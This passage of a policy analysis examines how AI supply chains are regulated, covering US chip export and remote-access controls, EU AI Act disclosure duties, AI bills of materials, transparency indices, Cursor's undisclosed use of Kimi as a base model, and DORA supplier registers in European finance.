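For many years American export law mostly did not cover this possibility. In 2009 the Commerce Department advised that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014. Export controls therefore did not stop a data centre in a third country from renting chips to a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy them, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Megaspeed, the chip importer with the complicated ownership structure, drew attention to this gap because it is suspected of selling Chinese firms remote access to American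 chips, as McQue reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

The November 2026 rule narrows the gap by controlling the hardware behind the service. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The duty also covers later changes in use, so if our Malaysian operator buys chips for local customers and then rents a large number to a Chinese firm, the operator needs a licence for the new use. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

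"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to one data centre or to several that share work as a unified whole, so an operator with linked sites must add up their processing performance.

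The rule requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to check their customers thoroughly, including their direct and indirect ownership. This is in effect a know-your-customer rule, but it works through the licence for the chip rather than a general duty on cloud companies. A data centre in Virginia that buys its chips in the United States exports nothing, so the new control does not appear to cover it, even if it rents the chips to the same Chinese firm.

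In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The rule also covered foreign resellers of the companies' services. It was still not final in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI reporting provisions. Its identification provisions rested on a 2021 order.

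Congress has since considered both weaker and stronger measures. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department control remote access as it controls exports. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would allow cloud companies to report suspected misuse but not require them to, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Voluntary reporting could help a company that wants to cooperate but worries about its customers' confidentiality, though it would do little about an operator that profits from not asking about its customers. The defence bill goes further and would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official whom Shepardson and Freifeld quote.

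In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed its own restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, some involving computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but excludes access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. This exclusion resembles the older American position that remote use did not count as export.

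| Rule or proposal | Link that somebody must know | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry due diligence | Foundry to chip designer, and the designer's parent | In force; tightened in November 2026 |
| 2025 diffusion rule | Seller to destination, worldwide | Never enforced; rescinded in November 2026 |
| Licences for five more countries | Seller to recipient, and the recipient's parent | In force since 19 November 2026 |
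| Chip Security Act | Chip to its present location | In the defence bill; not law |
| November 2026 remote access rule | Data centre to large customers, and their parents | In force; comments open until 19 January 2027 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Chip to remote foreign user | Passed by the House; not law |
| 2024 customer-identification rule | American cloud company to foreign customer | Draft |
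| Cloud Security Act | Cloud company to suspicious customer | Introduced; reporting would be voluntary |
| China's draft controls | Exporter to foreign recipient of the technology | Draft |

### One training run on four clouds

Some rules aim at the training run and not the customer. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations (FLOP), and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. That is about 40% of an H100's peak, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so the developer needs

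10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips.

If four cloud companies each host a quarter of the work, each supplies about 7,200 chips and sees 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. A law requiring cloud companies to report any run above 10²⁶ operations would produce no reports, even though nobody had broken it. The developer need not be trying to hide the run, since large developers often rent from several companies because no single one has enough spare capacity.

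The developer knows the total computation used, so the simplest solution is to make the developer report it. The European Union's AI Act does this by requiring a company to notify the European Commission when training a general-purpose model takes more than 10²⁵ operations in total, however many cloud providers it used. The American executive order of 2023 had a similar rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ until it was revoked. It also required anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and capacity (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). This second requirement would have missed the example because it applied to a single data centre with a peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision.

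Developers' reports are reliable only if developers are honest, and a foreign developer may be beyond the regulator's reach. As a check, each cloud company would report customers above a lower threshold, and a regulator would add up the amounts. For a run of size C split evenly between n clouds, the reporting threshold can be no higher than C/n if the regulator is to detect the run. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, that is 2.5 × 10²⁵ with four clouds and 10²⁵ with ten. Lower thresholds bring in more customers whose work is of no interest to the regulator. The regulator also has to recognise that four accounts, perhaps in the names of four subsidiaries, belong to the same developer. This requires an organisational map of ownership, which no cloud company can supply from its own records.

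The November 2026 rule doesn't require adding up operations across data centres, because it counts capacity instead. Each of the four data centres in the example has about 114 million units of processing performance, more than nine times the threshold, so each would come under the rule separately if the developer were Chinese. But the rule also covers much smaller projects. A customer with 760 H100s, exactly at the threshold, would need more than ten years to complete the same training run. That may suit a control on what Chinese companies can do with American chips, since many dangerous uses need less computing power than a record-breaking training run. The rule would be far too broad for identifying the largest models.

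### Enforceable, but blunt

Curl and Rozenshtein give four reasons why chips are easier to regulate than other inputs to AI. An owner can keep others from using a chip, whereas anyone can copy a dataset. Officials can measure computing power. Large training runs take place in buildings that use a lot of electricity, and some of these buildings are visible in satellite images. Finally, the supply chain is extremely concentrated: they put Nvidia's share of AI chip design at 80–95% and TSMC's share of advanced manufacturing at about 90%.

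This argument is convincing for foundries and designers, but less so further down the chain. A regulator can know every company that makes advanced chips, but will struggle to know every reseller or every company that rents out warehouses of servers. Curl and Rozenshtein themselves stress that the certainty of detection deters people more than the size of the penalty. For the remote access rule, that certainty depends on whether officials can inspect foreign data centres and trace their customers' owners. The threat of losing future chip supplies gives honest operators a reason to cooperate, but it doesn't remove the need to catch the others.

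The same paper describes chip controls as among the bluntest tools available, because a chip is as useful for medical research and climate modelling as for weapons. A rule's bluntness depends partly on how far down the supply chain it reaches. The diffusion rule treated whole countries differently, while the November rule distinguishes between customers, so a Malaysian hospital and a Chinese AI company that rent from the same data centre get different treatment. The November rule also makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. Each such refinement requires someone to collect more information.

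The privacy objection is strongest for the exception for recommender systems, because a cloud company must know what a customer is running to apply it. A declaration from the customer would protect confidentiality but would be easy to falsify, so spot checks by an independent auditor seem a reasonable compromise. Checking a customer's identity and owners reveals little about the customer's work, and the company already knows how many chips it has rented out. Location signals also raise less concern, because they locate a machine in a data centre and need not reveal its workload.

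Cost is a bigger problem for small cloud companies than for large ones. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider whether to serve Chinese customers from separate equipment, which would make it harder to shift work to wherever chips are free. However, most customers fall below the threshold. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, 760 H100s cost about $13 million a year. A company that spends that much will normally have a written contract and a named contact, so checking its identity adds little cost. Tracing its ultimate parent through several countries can cost much more. Public ownership registers and an organisational map with reliable sources would make that tracing easier.

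Chip companies also worry about lost sales. They accept some export controls, which the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) called "an important tool for safeguarding national security" in its comments on the diffusion rule, but they are concerned about how many buyers a rule affects. A worldwide licensing system delays sales to thousands of harmless customers, whereas a rule that singles out the few customers of concern need not affect the others. Better records therefore benefit the industry to some extent, although it has to pay for them.

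More efficient training is a harder problem for chip controls, which assume that computing power is a good stand-in for what a model can do. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that this may stop being true. Suppose the computation needed for a given model halves every year. After three years, a model that took 10²⁶ operations takes 1.25 × 10²⁵, and a rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ no longer covers it. Regulators can lower the threshold, but each cut brings in more developers and makes the records harder to check. Efficiency gains also help companies with many chips train still better models. Controls may therefore preserve a lead at the frontier even as they lose the ability to keep any fixed capability out of reach.

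The remaining objection is that a country cut off from foreign chips will make its own. Curl and Rozenshtein think chip controls are valuable in the short term but may prove counterproductive in the long term. Supporters can reply that domestic chips need the same scarce lithography machines, which is the reasoning behind the MATCH Act. The scarcity of these machines could delay substitutes for years, but it does not rule them out. Regular estimates of China's progress would help. The China AI Power Report Act, which two senators introduced in August 2026, would require an annual assessment of China's chips, factories, data centres and computing capacity, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026).

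Chokepoints also give China ways to respond. China produces almost all of the world's gallium, a metal that chipmakers use, so Akimitsu's concentration index for gallium production is close to 9,800. This concentration comes from refining rather than geology, so other countries could build their own capacity. Until they do, the United States depends on China for some of the materials used to make the chips it is trying to control.

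## What must companies disclose about the models and data they build on?

Companies can share models and datasets as downloads, without the invoices and customs declarations that a shipment of chips leaves, so a government that wants to know which companies build on which models and data usually has to require disclosure. In the transcription example, rules could require developer A to give information to B (which builds on A's language model), to a regulator or to the public. They could also require B and the clinics to report to A on how the model performs.

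Most existing disclosure duties come from the European Union's AI Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, strengthening some of these duties and postponing others. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). California has a narrower law on training data.

### What A must tell B

Article 53 of the AI Act requires whoever puts a general-purpose model on the market to give documentation to firms that intend to build it into their own AI systems. These firms must be able to understand from the documentation what the model can and cannot do. Annex XII, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, architecture, number of parameters and licence, and the type and provenance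 of its training data.

The duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for the first year. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, enforcement began in 2026 for new models and begins in 2027 for models already on the market.

Neither Annex XII nor Annex XI, which covers documentation for regulators, explicitly requires a developer to name the model it started from. That item appears only in the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which includes a form with a "model dependencies" field. A developer that made its model by modifying or fine-tuning general-purpose models already on the market lists their names and versions there. Both regulators and downstream firms may see the answer.

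The field for parent models is the most useful one on the form for mapping the supply chain, but a developer need not list a parent that was never put on the market, such as one of its own internal models. The field also does not clearly cover a model trained on another model's outputs, because such training does not modify the model that produced them.

Signatories promise to answer further questions from downstream firms within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not on the list. Companies that have not signed must still comply with Article 53 and show in some other way that they do, but they have not promised to fill in the form.

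Developers of openly licensed models do not have to prepare documentation for downstream firms or regulators unless the Act classes the model as a systemic risk. This exemption causes problems for firms that modify an open model enough to become the provider of a new one. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, notes that such a firm should document mainly its own changes and rely on the original developer's documentation for the rest. If the original model was exempt, that documentation may not exist. The developer may have published a model card instead, but about a third of the models on Hugging Face have no card.

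### Stronger duties for high-risk products

If B's product counts as high-risk, Article 25(4) will also require B and each supplier of a model, tool, service or component to make a written agreement that specifies the information, technical access and other help B needs to comply with the Act. The omnibus added AI models to the list of supplies that need an agreement. It also made breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

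But the omnibus also postponed the duty. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on sale by then will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

B's product may never be covered. Under the amended Act, AI used solely for user assistance, efficiency or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health. A tool that turns speech into notes could be a safety component or not, depending on whether its failure would endanger health. A tool that recommends doses would be much more likely to count as high-risk.

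Article 25(4) exempts free and open-source tools and components, but not general-purpose models. If B downloads an open model for a high-risk product, it may need a written agreement with a developer it has never contacted. Standard terms published alongside the licence might be enough, but the Act leaves this unclear. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may publish voluntary contract terms. These would help small firms that cannot bargain with a large supplier, but the provision allowing them lists only tools, services, components and processes, not models.

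Another part of Article 25 covers firms that turn an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. If B sold A's general chatbot as a dosing adviser, B would become the provider of a high-risk system, and A would have to give B technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many developers will probably add that restriction to their terms, since they would lose only some customers in high-risk fields.

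### What regulators and the public receive

Regulators can obtain more detail than companies that build on a model can, but only on request. Annex XI of the EU AI Act covers the computation and energy used in training, the main design choices, and how the developer obtained and selected its data. Under the code of practice, a request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. National authorities must go through the AI Office. Signatories keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after a model's release.

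These powers are better suited to investigating a failure than to issuing a warning. In an investigation, the AI Office knows which model failed and can ask about its parent models. If someone found a dangerous flaw in A's model, however, the AI Office would need a list of the models and products descended from it, which these provisions don't provide.

Developers must publish a summary of the content they used for training, even for open models. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that they must use the AI Office's template. The code only encourages them to publish the rest of the form. The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, criticised this and asked for public reporting. Its objection seems fair for the base model, because patients and doctors have no other official way to learn which model a product uses.

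California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish documentation of their training data. According to CADE Project's *California implements training data transparency rules for generative AI systems*, the law covers generative AI released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. The twelve categories of documentation include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data, but they do not include the name of a base model.

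Folks, a lawyer, explains that the law also covers firms that substantially modify a system and, in some cases, firms that deploy one. B might therefore have to describe its hospital records. But the law applies to systems intended for public use, so it may not cover a tool that only clinics can buy. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* lists further exemptions for security, aircraft operation and national defence.

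AB 2013 does little to ensure that disclosures are useful. It requires a "high-level" summary without defining the term, and Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law has no compliance mechanism and no provision on trade secrets. Folks thinks private lawsuits are possible, but until a court rules on one, developers can largely decide how much detail is enough.

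### Reports back to the developer

Article 26 of the AI Act will require a clinic that uses a high-risk system to monitor it and inform the provider of problems. After a serious incident, the clinic will have to tell the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. These duties start on the same postponed dates as the written agreements.

In the transcription example, B is the system's provider. No article requires B to pass the clinic's report on to A, even though the fault may lie in A's language model and affect every other product that uses it. If A's model poses a systemic risk, A must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, but it can report only those it hears about. A and B could agree in their contract to share reports. Adding such a clause to the AI Office's voluntary terms would be an easy improvement.

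| Flow of information | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer to firms that build on the model | Documentation under Article 53 and Annex XII | Applies; enforceable for new models, and from 2027 for older ones |
| Suppliers to the provider of a high-risk system | Written agreement under Article 25(4) | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Model developer to regulator | Documentation under Article 53 and Annex XI, on request | Applies; same enforcement dates as for Annex XII |
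| Model developer to public | EU summary of training content | Applies; same enforcement dates as for Annex XII |
| Developer or modifier to public | California's AB 2013 | In force since January 2026 |
| Clinic or other deployer to system provider | Monitoring and incident reports under Article 26 | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| System provider to model developer | No explicit duty | Depends on the contract |

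### What a bill of materials would add

These duties mostly produce documents for people to read. An AI bill of materials is instead a machine-readable list of a system's models, datasets and software, so a firm with hundreds of products can search them all for a faulty component in seconds. It extends the software bill of materials, which security teams already use to find programs that contain vulnerable code.

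For the transcription product, B's list might look like this:

| Component | What B can record | What B may not know |
|---|---|---|
| B's transcription model | Version, date, file fingerprint, parents, test results | How it behaves in clinics that B has not tested |
| A's language model | Supplier, name, version, licence, how B gets access to it | Its training datasets, and whether it descends from another model |
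| Records from hospitals C and D | Source, dates, permissions, how B removed patients' names | Whether C mixed in a public set of sample notes |
| Software libraries | Supplier, name, version, licence | Changes that their authors did not announce |

A file fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. It lets B check that the model it downloaded is the one A documented. The code of practice's form has a field for this evidence, but marks it for regulators, not downstream firms. That seems a mistake for models that anyone can download, since the fingerprint reveals nothing about how the model works.

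In 2021, the US agency NTIA set out seven minimum fields for a list of software components: supplier, component name, version, other identifiers, dependency relationships, the list's author and the time it was written. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a draft update in August 2025. The 2021 fields were designed for software, and a model's version number does not show what data it was trained on.

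Two common formats have added fields for AI. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added separate profiles for AI models and datasets in version 3.0, released in 2024. CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, added support in 2023 for describing machine learning models, including their datasets and limitations. Suppliers can use these formats to record what a model was built from, but they can still withhold that information.

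The AI Act does not require a bill of materials. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require one for most products with software from December 2027, but the list need only cover top-level dependencies (a product's parents in the supply chain graph, not more distant ancestors).

### How much companies reveal in practice

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic evidence. It is the third edition of a project that scores developers on 100 indicators, which cover the resources behind a model, the model itself and its use after release. A company gets a point for each indicator its public information satisfies. The 2025 edition covers thirteen companies. Seven, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted reports on their own flagship models. The researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic, Mistral and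 DeepSeek, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Wan and colleagues found that companies revealed least about training data, training compute, and how their models were used and what effects that use had. Mapping the start and end of the supply chain requires much the same information.

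Part of the fall comes from a change in the test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. The newcomers cannot account for all of the fall. The thirteen companies averaged 40, or about 520 points in total. Even if all four newcomers had scored only 14, the lowest score any company got, the other nine would average (520 − 56) ÷ 9, or about 52. It is difficult to tell from the averages how much of the rest of the fall reflects greater secrecy and how much reflects stricter indicators.

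The index measures what companies publish, so a company can score low and still obey EU law. A developer could give B everything in Annex XII under a confidentiality agreement and earn no points. The scores also cover models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer ones have since replaced. They show reasonably well what an outsider could learn in late 2025, but customers may have known more.

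Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examined how 13 organisations document the effects of their models after release. It found uneven progress and warned that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private rather than public disclosure.

There is much less evidence on legal compliance. The law firm Goodwin (2026) compared the first documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published under AB 2013. OpenAI's was a short summary that touched on each of the twelve categories, while Anthropic's was more structured. Goodwin expects other developers to copy these early examples. If they do, two companies' interpretation of "high-level" could become the industry standard without any regulator's approval. The European Commission has had enforcement powers for only a few months, which is too short a time to judge whether Article 53 works.

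### A coding model with an unnamed parent

In March 2026 Cursor, a company that makes programming software, released a coding model called Composer 2. The announcement did not mention that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Users noticed a reference to Kimi in the model's technical identifiers and asked for an explanation. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that Cursor confirmed it had built on Kimi. A Cursor founder called the omission a miss, and the company corrected the announcement within days.

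Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 went into its base model, and the rest into Cursor's own training. This is a good reason to regard Composer 2 as substantially Cursor's work, but a weaker one for not naming the base model. A flaw or bias in a base model can survive a great deal of further training, and customers who want to test for it need to know which model was used.

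Existing disclosure law would have done little to inform Cursor's users. The code's form has a field for the base model, but Cursor has not signed the code, and the form goes to regulators and to firms that build the model into their own systems, not to programmers who subscribe to an app. AB 2013 requires disclosures about data but not about base models.

The clearest duty to name Kimi in public came from its licence. In *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user quoted a clause requiring products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Whether the clause bound Cursor would depend on its revenue and on any separate agreement with Moonshot. Still, a licence can require public naming that neither the EU nor California requires, at least when the developer of the parent model wants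 the credit.

The correction had a lasting but limited effect. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article on the successor, Composer 2.5, identifies Kimi K2.5 as the model's base but lists the additional training data as undisclosed. A lineage map can now include the edge from Kimi to Composer, but not the edges from Cursor's datasets.

One case cannot show how common such omissions are. Users found this one because an identifier revealed it, and a more careful company could probably have kept its base model secret for longer.

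### Trade secrets and security

Developers have a serious argument against wider disclosure. Choosing, cleaning and mixing data is expensive, and a detailed account of how they did it would let rivals copy the result without paying for the experiments. Rivals could also approach a developer's data suppliers if it had to list them. Disclosure can also weaken security, because attackers who know that a product is built on a certain open model can download that model and practise on it before they attack the product.

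The usual reply is tiered access, which gives each recipient only the detail it needs. The code's form already works this way. The AI Office can see a model's parameter count to two significant figures, but national authorities and downstream firms see only a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. Regulators can see how and why the developer made its main training decisions, but downstream firms cannot. Recipients must keep what they learn confidential and protect it against hackers.

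Tiered access answers the objection fairly well for regulators, who do not sell competing models, but less well for downstream firms, many of which compete with their suppliers. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) notes that Cursor competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models. Anything these suppliers tell customers about training could help Cursor build a replacement. Developers therefore have reason to tell downstream firms as little as possible, even under a confidentiality agreement, which would be hard to enforce once an engineer has read the document.

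The AI Act protects trade secrets unevenly. Article 53 preserves them when a developer informs downstream firms. The equivalent clause in Article 25 refers to paragraphs 2 and 3 but not to the written agreements in paragraph 4. This may be a drafting error, and suppliers will probably insist on secrecy terms anyway. B could then have information that it needs for its safety assessment but cannot show to the clinics.

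The objection is stronger for a data-mixing recipe, which is a real secret, than for the name of a parent model, which reveals little about what the developer did next. After Composer 2, Cursor went on to sell a successor whose parent was publicly known. The security argument for hiding the name is also weak if curious users can find it within days, as they did with Composer 2. Customers need the name to check for known flaws, and withholding it leaves them worse informed than a determined attacker. The case for disclosing known failures is even stronger, because hiding them protects a supplier's reputation more than its inventions.

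IBM's score of 95 suggests that a company can publish nearly everything the index asks about and stay in business. But IBM earns most of its money from other products, and its models do not compete at the frontier, so its example may not persuade OpenAI. A sensible compromise would require developers to publish known limitations and the names of parent models, and to disclose data sources to regulators, but let them keep detailed recipes private unless investigators need them. A court can also order a company to produce evidence, but only after somebody has sued.

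### Can single links add up to a map?

In principle, if every firm truthfully listed the direct parents of each component it made, the lists together would contain every edge in the supply chain graph. No firm would need to see beyond its own accountability horizon. Someone would only have to collect the lists and match the names.

Current rules don't fully meet any of these conditions. Developers of most open models don't have to give downstream firms documentation. Firms that make only small changes to a model may not count as providers of a new one, in which case they don't have to either. Many developers haven't signed the code under which signatories name their models' parents, and nobody routinely collects this information from those that have. Disclosure is weaker for datasets than for models, because the form covers only broad categories such as web crawling, user data and publicly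 available datasets.

B could receive every document that A owes it and still believe that it had two separate sources, even though A and hospital C both used the same public set of sample notes. A would state on its form that it used "publicly available datasets", and is unlikely to mention such a small collection in its public summary. Article 53 does not apply to C because C is not a model developer.

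Longer chains are also less likely to be fully disclosed. Suppose each link has an 80% chance of appearing in somebody's disclosure, independently of the others. The chance that all *k* links in a chain are disclosed is then 0.8ᵏ, which is 64% for two links, 51% for three and 33% for five. A rule that gets most links disclosed can therefore still leave most long chains incomplete.

Real gaps are not independent, however. If A hides its model's parent, the same part of the history is missing for every product built on A's model, and a single disclosure by A would fill all of those gaps. Regulators with limited staff should therefore begin with the models that most other firms build on, including popular open models that the AI Act now exempts. Disclosing the parent's name and version would be a small burden even for a volunteer developer.

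Collecting the lists is the harder political step. The AI Office could hold them confidentially, much as some other industries keep registers of their suppliers, and tell firms only when a component they use turns out to be faulty. The register would depend on honest entries, and it could not include risks that a supplier has failed to notice, a possibility that *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* raises. But it would let the AI Office look up which models were built on a faulty one without writing to every developer in Europe.

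## What happened when other industries had to map their suppliers?

European finance already has a confidential supplier register of the kind the AI Office would need. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to record their technology contracts and give the records to supervisors. The registers had many errors at first, but supervisors have used them to identify the suppliers that much of the industry depends on. An older American rule reaches much further up the supply chain. It makes companies investigate whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold in their products come from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, but most companies that investigate still cannot tell where their minerals came from.

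### What a bank records

A DORA register is a set of linked tables that list a firm's contracts, the providers behind them, and the business functions each service supports. For each provider, the firm enters a standard identifier, its country and its ultimate parent company. If the service supports a "critical or important" function, the firm also records how hard the provider would be to replace and whether it has a plan for leaving it.

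Another table covers subcontractors. The direct provider has rank 1, its subcontractor has rank 2, and so on, with no fixed limit on the number of ranks. The firm has to list only the subcontractors whose failure would disrupt a service that supports a critical or important function.

Suppose a bank becomes a new customer of B, the seller of the transcription product, and uses the product to record payment instructions given by phone. B gets its language model from A as an online service, and A rents chips from a cloud company.

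| Field | The bank's entry | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, rank 1 | B, its identifier and its parent | Which version of B's product the bank uses |
| Subcontractor, rank 2 | A | Which of A's models B uses |
| Subcontractor, rank 3 | The cloud company | Whether A could move to another one |
| Type of service | Software as a service | That the service is AI |
| Ease of replacement | Difficult | How long it would take to test a substitute for A's model |

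The standard list of service types (fourth row) has nineteen entries, including data analysis, computation and three kinds of cloud service, but none for AI. A supervisor who wanted to find AI suppliers would have to search for them by name.

Some dependence on AI may not appear at all. If a cloud company hosts a copy of A's model and sells access to it, the bank might reasonably list only the cloud company, since A doesn't help run the service. If the bank downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines, it probably has no service contract to record.

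### Errors in the first registers

In 2024 the three European Supervisory Authorities, which coordinate the supervision of banks, insurers and securities markets, ran a trial with about 1,000 volunteer firms. Only 6.5% of the registers passed all 116 automatic checks, but half of the rest failed fewer than five. Many of the errors were compulsory fields that firms had left blank.

The number of failed checks is a poor measure of how useful a register is. A wrong contract date does little harm, but a missing identifier can hide the shared dependence that supervisors are looking for. Suppose three banks each buy from a different software firm, and all three firms use A's model. The shared dependence shows up only when supervisors combine the banks' registers. Even then, they may miss it if one bank lists A's Irish subsidiary, another lists its American parent, and neither gives a code that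 connects the two.

The authorities and the European Commission disagreed over which identifier suppliers should use. The authorities wanted every corporate supplier to have a legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that works worldwide and usually costs less than €100 a year. The Commission insisted on also accepting the free numbers in EU business registers. The authorities objected that a second system would complicate the work, but the Commission made the final decision. The saving for each supplier seems small compared with the effort of matching two sets of codes.

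Compulsory filing began in spring 2025. Supervisors' software sent back files that failed basic checks, and firms had to correct them. These checks can show that an answer is present and correctly formatted, but not that it is true. A bank that had never asked B about its subcontractors could file a register that passed the checks but omitted A.

### Nineteen critical suppliers

The authorities used the registers to decide which suppliers needed direct oversight. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), a notice from the securities markets authority, the authorities first collected the register data and then assessed each provider of information and communications technology (ICT) against four criteria. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the criteria set by the law: how badly a provider's failure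 would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are, how much those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it.

On 18 November 2025 the European Supervisory Authorities designated 19 companies as critical ICT third-party providers under DORA. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom among them. The others include data centre operators and specialist financial technology firms, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*.

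The registers record each bank's own judgement of how hard its suppliers would be to replace, which the maps of the AI industry built from web data do not include. A bank may understate the difficulty to avoid questions about its planning, but supervisors can compare answers from many customers of the same supplier.

Before DORA, a national supervisor could ask a bank about its cloud contract, but financial supervisors had no EU-wide register of such contracts and no joint power to oversee the cloud company. They can now demand information from a designated company, inspect it and recommend changes. If it refuses to cooperate with an investigation, they can impose daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months.

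The recommendations are not binding. As a last resort, national supervisors can make banks stop using a supplier that ignores them, but this threat is least credible for the most important suppliers, because banks would have no alternative. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report that regulators' control over cloud providers could also be limited, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

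DORA also makes financial firms report serious technology incidents. The first annual report on these incidents attributed a third of failures to third parties (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). When one bank reports a fault at a supplier, supervisors can check the registers for other firms that use that supplier and ask whether they have the same problem.

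### Where the AI developers are

No specialist model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral AI, is on the list of 19. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM are on it and also develop models, but financial firms depend on them for much else. The registers are confidential, so outsiders cannot count how many firms list a specialist developer. A bank that contracts directly with OpenAI should list it in its register, but a bank that uses the same models through another company's software may not.

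At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, regulators signalled that DORA's oversight could eventually extend to specialist AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026). Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) attributes this to the industry's growing dependence on outside technology. DORA defines technology services broadly, so designating an AI company would probably not need a new law. Supervisors would need good evidence of indirect use, however, and the subcontractor table is the part of the register that banks find hardest to complete from their own files.

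Britain created similar powers without first building a comparable register. A 2023 law lets the Treasury designate "critical third parties" to the financial system, and the regulators' detailed rules took effect in January 2025. The regulators did not propose collecting registers of firms' important supplier contracts until December 2024. A year after the rules took effect, the Treasury had designated no companies, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. Missing data can explain only part of the delay, since the largest cloud companies were obvious candidates from the start.

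Financial authorities have warned about firms relying on the same AI suppliers. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that the top three model providers accounted for 44% of those firms named, and the top three cloud providers for 73%. In April 2025 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using the same few models could make the same mistakes at the same time. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together authorities from the major economies, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were at an early stage in monitoring these risks and lacked data.

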